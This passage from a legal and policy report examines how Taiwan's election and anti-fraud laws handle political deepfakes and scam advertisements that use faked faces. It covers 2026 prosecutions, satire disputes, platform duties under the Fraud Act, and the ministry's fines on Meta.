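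In the Taichung case, the prosecutors wanted the offence to apply from an earlier date, pointing out that courts punish candidates who buy votes before registering, as long as they later run. Both courts replied that spreading falsehoods is closer to defamation than to bribery, and that an earlier date would make the offence too uncertain. The first five polls had included Terry Gou, a businessman who never registered.

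The rule leaves a gap in the 2023 amendments. Prospective candidates can use the removal procedure from the day of the election notice, but spreading a deepfake of them is not an election offence until they register.

### The 2026 campaign

A case from June 2026 illustrates this gap. A man surnamed Wu reposted a fake photo on Facebook that showed Puma Shen, the DPP's candidate for mayor of Taipei, with a naked woman and what looked like drugs. Investigators ran the image through several detection programs and concluded that it was a deepfake. Wu admitted knowing it was fake. Prosecutors nevertheless treated the case as aggravated defamation, which carries at most two years in prison, and deferred prosecution for two years on condition that Wu attend ten legal education sessions. Taipei Times' *Man who reposted fake photo of Puma Shen granted deferred prosecution* (2026) mentions Wu's remorse,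 clean record and apology, and Shen's consent to the deal.

The timing probably explains why prosecutors did not use the deepfake offence. Wu posted the photo on 7 June, more than two months before the election notice, so Shen could not yet have registered. A January 2026 draft amendment to the Criminal Code on insult and defamation by deepfake might have helped in such cases. What became of the draft is unclear, and prosecutors relied on the existing defamation offence in Wu's case.

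Cases multiplied in October and November. *Tackling doubt and distrust* (Chew, 2026) reported that by 16 November police had handled 251 cases of election disinformation, and judicial authorities were investigating 145 of them, with 193 Taiwanese suspects. Smears against candidates and the people around them were the most common type, but police also found invented polls, false voting information and rumours of election fraud. By 3 December, after the vote, the Interior Ministry had counted 316 cases, of which police had referred 188. The 21 deepfakes the ministry reported would make up about 7% of that total. These figures cannot show whether disinformation had grown since 2024, because that year's count of 290 cases came from prosecutors and was taken before the vote.

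Two of the 2026 cases look closer to the deepfake offence than Wu's. One is the Yunlin inquiry into the videos about Liu Chien-kuo, which insinuated that he had affairs with several female politicians, according to 三立新聞網. Prosecutors cited a seven-year maximum sentence, which applies only to the deepfake offence. They had announced no charges when they opened the inquiry in October, and its outcome is unclear.

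In the other case, Taoyuan prosecutors indicted the man who had reposted the fake recording of Shen and asked for a one-year sentence. The recording appeared four weeks before the vote, when Shen was a candidate, so the facts fit the deepfake offence. If a court judges the case under that offence, it will have to decide how much a person must know about a clip to be guilty of reposting it half an hour after finding it online.

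### Spreaders outside Taiwan

Taiwanese prosecutors mostly reach people who share a fake rather than those who made it, who may be abroad. Wu's photo first appeared on X, posted by an account whose IP address investigators traced to China. Prosecutors opened a separate inquiry into who had made the image, but they can't compel a suspect in China to appear in court. Chew reports that Kuo Shih-chieh, a deputy head of the National Police Agency, told reporters it was hard to establish whether election disinformation came from China because the spreaders use virtual private networks to hide their location.

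The investigation by BBC Verify and The Reporter into more than 500 fake videos shows how far outsiders can trace such a network. According to 洪, many of the videos carried the watermark "noxparable" or came from accounts with that name. Some accounts that spread them had links to Borderless, a Chinese company that Taiwan's National Security Bureau had accused of influence operations. Accounts that posed as Taiwanese used mainland China's simplified characters and posted mostly during office hours.

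The link to the company is the most useful of these clues for prosecutors. Simplified characters and regular hours suggest an organised operation from China, but they don't identify anyone a court could try. The remedy that worked at this scale was reporting accounts to Meta, without involving the courts. The government reported nearly 2,700 accounts connected to Chinese information operations, and Meta removed them.

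The Anti-Infiltration Act raises the sentence for people in Taiwan who work for someone abroad. In the Taichung case, it applied to Lin Hsien-yuan and Su, but Lin Jingdong was not a defendant. Prosecutors can use it only if they find a local partner, and a network that posts directly from China may not need one.

### The risk to satire

The dispute over Wei Chun-yu's cooking-oil video, which imitated President Lai's voice, raised the opposite worry, that the authorities might pursue people they should leave alone. Wei released the video on 24 July 2026 to rally support for a KMT protest the next day. According to Wei, police came to the house within two days and asked whether Wei had made the video and would take it down. The National Police Agency replied that the officers had only checked facts and had never asked Wei to remove the video.

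The Presidential Office argued that the law protects parody but does not allow people to use someone's voice without permission. Lin recounts that the KMT alleged attempted censorship and selective enforcement. The Presidential Office's distinction is partly reasonable, since a cloned voice can deceive people who would recognise an impressionist. But it would also forbid clones that deceive nobody, and this one probably deceived nobody. The charge of selective enforcement is harder to assess without a comparable video about a KMT politician. The disputed video was still online in October.

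Wei could not have committed the deepfake offence because Lai was not a candidate. A satirist who imitated a candidate would still have two defences under Article 104. The deepfake must be able to make people believe it is real, and Supreme Court rulings from 2017 require the speaker to have stated an invented, specific fact that they knew was false. The same rulings allow people to raise reasonable doubts about matters of public interest even if they cannot prove them.

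These defences do not automatically apply to other crimes. The Supreme Prosecutors Office's legal research centre (最高檢察署法學研究中心) lists forgery, defamation and breaches of personal-data law as possible charges over political deepfakes. The Interior Ministry raised the same three in Wei's case. None of them requires an election or a registered candidate, so satirists face this risk even outside election periods.

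Obvious exaggeration can also cause trouble during a campaign. In October 2026 a mock film poster showed Chiang Wan-an, the KMT mayor of Taipei, as a gunman eliminating Shen and two other opponents. Nobody would have taken the scene literally, but some voters might have thought Chiang's campaign had made the poster. Chiang's office denied making it and reported the poster to the police.

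## Making platforms act against scam advertisements with faked faces

When someone puts a celebrity's face on a false investment offer, Taiwan can punish the scammer under the Criminal Code and the platform that sold the advertising space under the Fraud Act.

### The scammer's sentence

In May 2023 the legislature added deepfake fraud to Article 339-4 of the Criminal Code, which punishes aggravated fraud with one to seven years in prison and a fine of up to NT$1 million (about US$32,000). The article already covered fraudsters who pose as officials, work in groups of three or more, or deceive the public through broadcasting or the internet. Shan reported in *Legislature passes stiffer jail, fine for deepfake fraud* that officials argued deepfake fraud could harm society more than other fraud.

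The addition makes little difference to scam advertisements, because anyone who runs one on Facebook is already using the internet to deceive the public. It matters more in private scams, such as when a caller clones a son's voice to ask a parent for money.

Article 44 of the Fraud Act raises both the minimum and maximum sentences by half, to 18 months and ten and a half years, if three or more people commit a fraud together and use a deepfake. A person who runs a criminal organisation that does this faces five to twelve years.

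The legislature amended the Act on 30 December 2025, mostly changing prison sentences and rules on bank accounts, according to Focus Taiwan's *Legislative Yuan passes law amendments to increase fraud penalties* (2025). Under the amended text, promulgated on 21 January 2026, a fraud of NT$1 million carries three to ten years in prison; the threshold was previously NT$5 million. A fraud of NT$100 million carries at least seven years. The amendments did not change the platforms' duties in Articles 27 to 33.

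### Which platforms the Fraud Act covers

Article 27 applies only to advertising platforms above a size that MODA sets. Under its September 2024 criteria, MODA considers how likely scammers are to advertise on a platform and whether its monthly visitors exceed 5% of Taiwan's population, or roughly 1.2 million people. MODA modelled this threshold on British and EU law, which set theirs at about 10%, but chose a lower figure because Taiwan's market is smaller. It judges the risk of scam advertising from official data, such as police statistics on illegal investment advertisements.

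That month, MODA designated Google (for its search engine and YouTube), Meta (for Facebook and Instagram), LY Corporation (for LINE), and TikTok. The list did not include Threads, Meta's text-based network. MODA must review the list regularly, partly because scammers may move to platforms not on it.

Most of the duties concern paid advertisements, but Article 33 requires platforms to restrict or remove any content that the authorities report as suspected fraud. The Act sets no fine for breaking that article.

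### A legal representative in Taiwan

Article 29 requires a foreign platform with no office or branch in Taiwan to appoint a legal representative there. The representative receives official documents and helps the company comply. According to Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan*, a note on the new rules, the four companies had until 31 October 2024 to name a representative, which could be a law firm. If a company refuses, Article 57 lets the authorities serve documents on it by public notice.

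TikTok, whose parent company is Chinese, took longer. TVBS News' *Taiwan brings tech giants under new anti-fraud regulations* (2025) reported that the Ministry of Economic Affairs and the Mainland Affairs Council, which handles relations with China, were still reviewing its application in June 2025.

Some KMT legislators think it is not enough for platforms to have a representative. In September 2026, Lai Shyh-bao and colleagues accused Meta of using a subsidiary to avoid responsibility and proposed requiring platforms to open branch offices that would share the platforms' liability, 三立新聞網 reported.

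### Who commissioned and paid for the advertisement

Article 30 requires a platform to verify both the advertiser and whoever funds the advertisement. Under MODA's verification rules, an advertiser can show original identity papers in person or send copies online. Online applicants must pass a further check, such as a digital signature, a bank account comparison, a live video call or a one-time password.

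These checks vary in strength. A bank comparison links the advertiser to an account holder the bank has already identified, whereas a one-time password may show only that someone controls a phone. Even a strong check may identify only a front company. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2025) warned that scammers could keep advertising through shell companies abroad, where Taiwanese investigators struggle to identify the people behind them.

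Article 31 requires each advertisement to carry a label identifying it as an advertisement, details of who commissioned and funded it, a permit number if the product needs one, and a notice if it uses a deepfake or AI-generated likeness. If space is short, the platform can label the advertisement and link to the rest of the information, according to the law firm Winkler Partners' guide, *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*. If the platform has verified both the commissioner and the funder and rated them low-risk, naming one of them is enough. The duties to verify and disclose identities took effect on 1 January 2025.

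### Disclosing a faked face

The Fraud Act defines a deepfake in nearly the same words as the election laws, but Article 31's disclosure rule covers only a person's "image". An advertisement that pairs a cloned voice with stock pictures may therefore fall outside it.

Winkler Partners explains that platforms should ask advertisers to declare AI-made likenesses and then show the notice in the advertisement. Scammers have no reason to declare theirs, but the platform pays the fine if the notice is missing, so it has a reason to look for undeclared fakes.

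Meta says it adds an "AI info" label to advertisements that people make or substantially edit with its own AI tools. It also labels those in which it detects industry-standard signals from other companies' tools, according to SETN's *涉違詐防條例挨罰千萬 Meta：逾99%時限內處置完成*. Scammers can evade this detection by removing the signals or using software that never adds them. Programs that look for flaws in the picture or sound may help, but their results can be inconclusive, as the police found with the Cheng Wen-tsan video.

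A platform could avoid having to judge whether an advertisement is a deepfake by comparing the faces in it with photographs of people whom scammers often imitate. If a famous banker appeared in an unrelated company's advertisement, staff could hold the advertisement until the banker confirmed the endorsement. This would also catch genuine footage with a false caption, which no deepfake detector would flag.

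Under MODA's voluntary labelling plan, the ministry will ask platforms either to label a fraudulent AI image or to take it down, depending on the law involved, according to Newtalk. A label would do little good on a scam advertisement because the false offer would stay online. The Fraud Act already requires platforms to remove such advertisements.

### Removal within 24 hours

Article 32 requires a platform to act once it knows that an advertisement is a scam or clearly involves fraud. If the police, MODA or another competent authority sends a notice, the platform has 24 hours to remove the advertisement, restrict access to it or stop showing it. The election laws allow 48 hours for a deepfake of a candidate. The authority doesn't have to prove that a face is fake, because the duty depends on the fraud. The platform must also suspend the advertiser's account and give the police the advertiser's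 details, along with any phone numbers or chat accounts in the advertisement.

Article 30 bans scam advertisements, but 總統府 (2024), the Presidential Office's official text of the Act, contains no fine for simply carrying one. MODA also cannot fine a platform for leaving up a scam that its own staff have found, because the fine for failing to remove an advertisement applies only after an official notice.

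This helps explain why the Criminal Investigation Bureau complained in 2025 of an "endless loop" in which officers reported scam advertisements, Meta removed them and the same ones came back, according to Taiwan News. A platform can meet every 24-hour deadline while the same advertisements keep returning.

Lawsuits by victims may put stronger pressure on platforms. A platform that breaks Article 32 is jointly liable with the advertiser and the funder to people who lost money because they believed the advertisement. Victims can claim the whole loss from the platform if the scammer has disappeared. The Act also lets them postpone court fees and choose a few people to sue on behalf of a larger group.

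A victim who paid before the authorities sent a notice would have to show that the platform already knew about the scam, which would be difficult because most of the evidence would be in the company's own records. It is unclear whether any victim has won compensation from a platform this way.

### The scale of the fines

| Duty | Article | Ordinary fine | Serious breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint a legal representative | 29 | NT$500,000 to 10 million | NT$2.5 million to 100 million |
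| Remove a scam advertisement, or suspend the account, after notice | 32 | NT$500,000 to 10 million | NT$2.5 million to 100 million |
| Verify advertisers and funders | 30 | NT$200,000 to 5 million | NT$1 million to 25 million |
| Disclose advertisers, funders and AI likenesses | 31 | NT$200,000 to 5 million | NT$1 million to 25 million |
| Adopt a fraud-prevention plan and publish a yearly transparency report | 30 | NT$200,000 to 5 million | NT$1 million to 25 million |
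| Give investigators stored records within three days | 37 | NT$100,000 to 2 million | NT$500,000 to 10 million |

MODA can fine a company again if it misses the deadline for correcting a breach.

The plan in the fifth row sets out how a platform assesses the risk of fraud, detects scams and assigns staff to deal with them. The companies had finished their plans by May 2025, according to TVBS News. In the transparency report, a platform counts the scam advertisements it removed and the accounts it suspended, so the public depends on the companies' own figures.

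### The 2025 fines on Meta

On 25 April 2025 the Criminal Investigation Bureau asked MODA to fine Meta for not disclosing who had sponsored 15 scam advertisements. On 22 May MODA issued its first fines under the Act, for two advertisements. MODA's original Chinese announcement (數位發展部, 2025) gives the fine as NT$500,000 for each advertisement. The English version, *Ministry of Digital Affairs Imposes Legal Sanctions on Meta*, gives NT$50,000, which must be a mistake because the legal minimum is NT$200,000.

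Huang Yen-nun, then digital minister, told legislators that MODA had issued fines over only two advertisements because Facebook had removed the others within 24 hours, Taipei Times reported. But the fines were for missing sponsor details, which Article 31 requires from the moment an advertisement appears. Removing the advertisement promptly satisfies Article 32 but does not undo the earlier breach of Article 31.

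On 30 June, MODA announced a harsher penalty, a fine of NT$15 million over 23 more cases of missing sponsor details. It found a "major systematic oversight" in how Facebook managed advertisements and gave Meta 30 days to fix it, according to Taipei Times. The total does not divide evenly by 23, so MODA probably set a single sum for a serious breach. At about that time, Winkler Partners noted that MODA had not yet issued criteria for what counts as serious.

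The third fine, in August, came from a dispute with Taipei's city government. The city reported 1,763 infractions to MODA, but 1,686 of them concerned information about advertisers, which Meta later gave to the police. The other 77 were advertisements that Meta had not removed within 24 hours, and MODA fined it NT$2.5 million for them, Taipei Times reported.

Meta blamed the city's paper notices, because staff had to type in long web addresses and could mistake a 1 for an l or a 0 for an O. MODA told Meta to handle paper documents faster, but it evidently thought the notices were part of the problem, since it also opened its online reporting system to every local government from 1 September. But Taipei had been sending the notices every day or two since May, so Meta had ample time to ask for electronic copies.

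| Fine on Meta | Breach | Cases | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| NT$1 million, May 2025 | Missing sponsor details | 2 | NT$500,000 |
| NT$15 million, June 2025 | Missing sponsor details | 23 | About NT$652,000 |
| NT$2.5 million, August 2025 | Late removal | 77 | About NT$32,500 |

Spread over all 1,763 infractions, the August fine comes to about NT$1,400 each.

### The first fine over an AI likeness

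None of the 2025 fines was for a missing AI notice. In August 2026 MODA fined Meta NT$5 million for breaching the rules on disclosing AI-generated or deepfake likenesses in advertisements. This was the ordinary maximum for that breach and apparently the first fine of its kind. MODA fined Meta another NT$5 million the same day over its handling of scam advertisements. It is unclear how many advertisements either fine covered, so the fine per advertisement cannot be calculated.

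Meta replied that it had dealt with more than 99% of the web addresses reported to it within 24 hours and was working with the authorities on the rest, according to SETN. This reply addresses the charge about scam advertisements, but only for those that were reported. Meta cited its "AI info" labels in response to the charge about disclosure. The fine suggests that MODA found advertisements that needed those labels but lacked them.

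The KMT legislators said MODA's fines averaged only NT$31,000 per case. They called for fixed penalty standards and for fines of up to the NT$100 million maximum. That maximum does not apply to a missing AI notice, for which the fine is at most NT$25 million, even for a serious breach. Clearer standards would still help, because the average fine per case fell by about 95% between June and August 2025.

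The five fines total NT$28.5 million, less than 0.02% of the NT$164.3 billion in fraud losses that the government's dashboard recorded over two years. Many of those losses had nothing to do with Meta, so the comparison doesn't show how much the company should have paid. But the fines alone seem too small to change how a company of Meta's size sells advertising.

### Removals and losses in 2026

MODA says the platforms are moving from reacting to scams to preventing them. In September 2026 it presented the companies' own figures in MODA's *Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Efforts to Combat Fraud at the Source*:

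- Meta removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026.
- LINE acted against 142,006 accounts involved in fraud between November 2024 and July 2026.
- TikTok removed 45,063 scam advertisements that authorities had reported in the six months to March 2026, and penalised 784 advertisers.
- Google blocked or removed 8.3 billion advertisements that broke its rules in 2025, but this figure is for the whole world.

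These numbers are hard to compare because each company counted something different, but Meta's figures allow a rough comparison over time. Meta removed more than 3.1 million scam advertisements between January and mid-July 2026, as 蘇 (2026) reported in *Meta最新數據公開！2026年主動下架 310萬詐騙廣告*. That is about 480,000 a month, compared with about 355,000 a month from March 2024 to the end of 2025. Meta may have become better at finding scams, or scammers may have placed more of them. Removal counts do not include how many scam advertisements people saw, which would be more informative.

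MODA's priorities for 2026 suggest that the problem the police described persisted. The ministry wanted platforms to strengthen their blacklists and identify related accounts, so that banned advertisers could not return under another name.

The loss figures are a single two-year total, so they also cannot show whether losses fell after the Act took effect. The KMT legislators also said that 90% of scam advertisements came from Meta's platforms, though Facebook's large audience may account for part of that share. A better measure would be how much money people lost each month to scams they first saw advertised on each platform.

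### Blocking a service

The Fraud Act contains two powers to block a service. Article 39 covers designated platforms that commit serious breaches. MODA can convene an expert panel and order internet providers to slow the platform's traffic, then to block the platform if it still does not comply. A platform that seriously breaches the duty to appoint a representative can be blocked without being slowed first. Article 58 left the cabinet to decide when these powers would take effect, and it is unclear whether the cabinet has done so.

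Article 42 is broader and took effect at once. In an emergency, it allows ministries and the police to order internet providers to block scam websites without an expert panel or court order. The 2024 text referred to the ministries "and" the police. The January 2026 amendment changed this to "or", which makes clear that either can act alone.

In December 2025, the Interior Ministry used Article 42 to order a one-year block on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network also known as RedNote. The ministry cited about 1,700 fraud cases since 2024 and the company's failure to respond to its requests. Xiaohongshu was not on MODA's September 2024 list of platforms, so the duties described above did not apply to it. The block was due to end in December 2026, and it is unclear whether the ministry will extend it.

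KMT politicians called the block an attack on free expression and asked why Facebook, which carried far more scams, stayed open. The ministry could answer that Meta has a representative in Taiwan and responds to notices. But Article 42 is meant to keep people away from "scam websites", and that term hardly fits a social network that people mostly use for travel tips and shopping advice. The block also cut off much lawful speech, and no judge had to approve it first.

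The everyday removal power carries a smaller risk of the same kind. A platform that leaves a reported advertisement up may face a fine and claims from victims, while Article 38 protects it from liability to users for anything it removes in carrying out the Act. A cautious company will therefore remove doubtful cases, and the Act gives the advertiser no appeal. The harm to political debate is probably limited, because the 24-hour rule covers only paid advertisements that involve fraud. In 2022 the communications regulator shelved a much broader bill on online platforms after critics warned it would lead to censorship.
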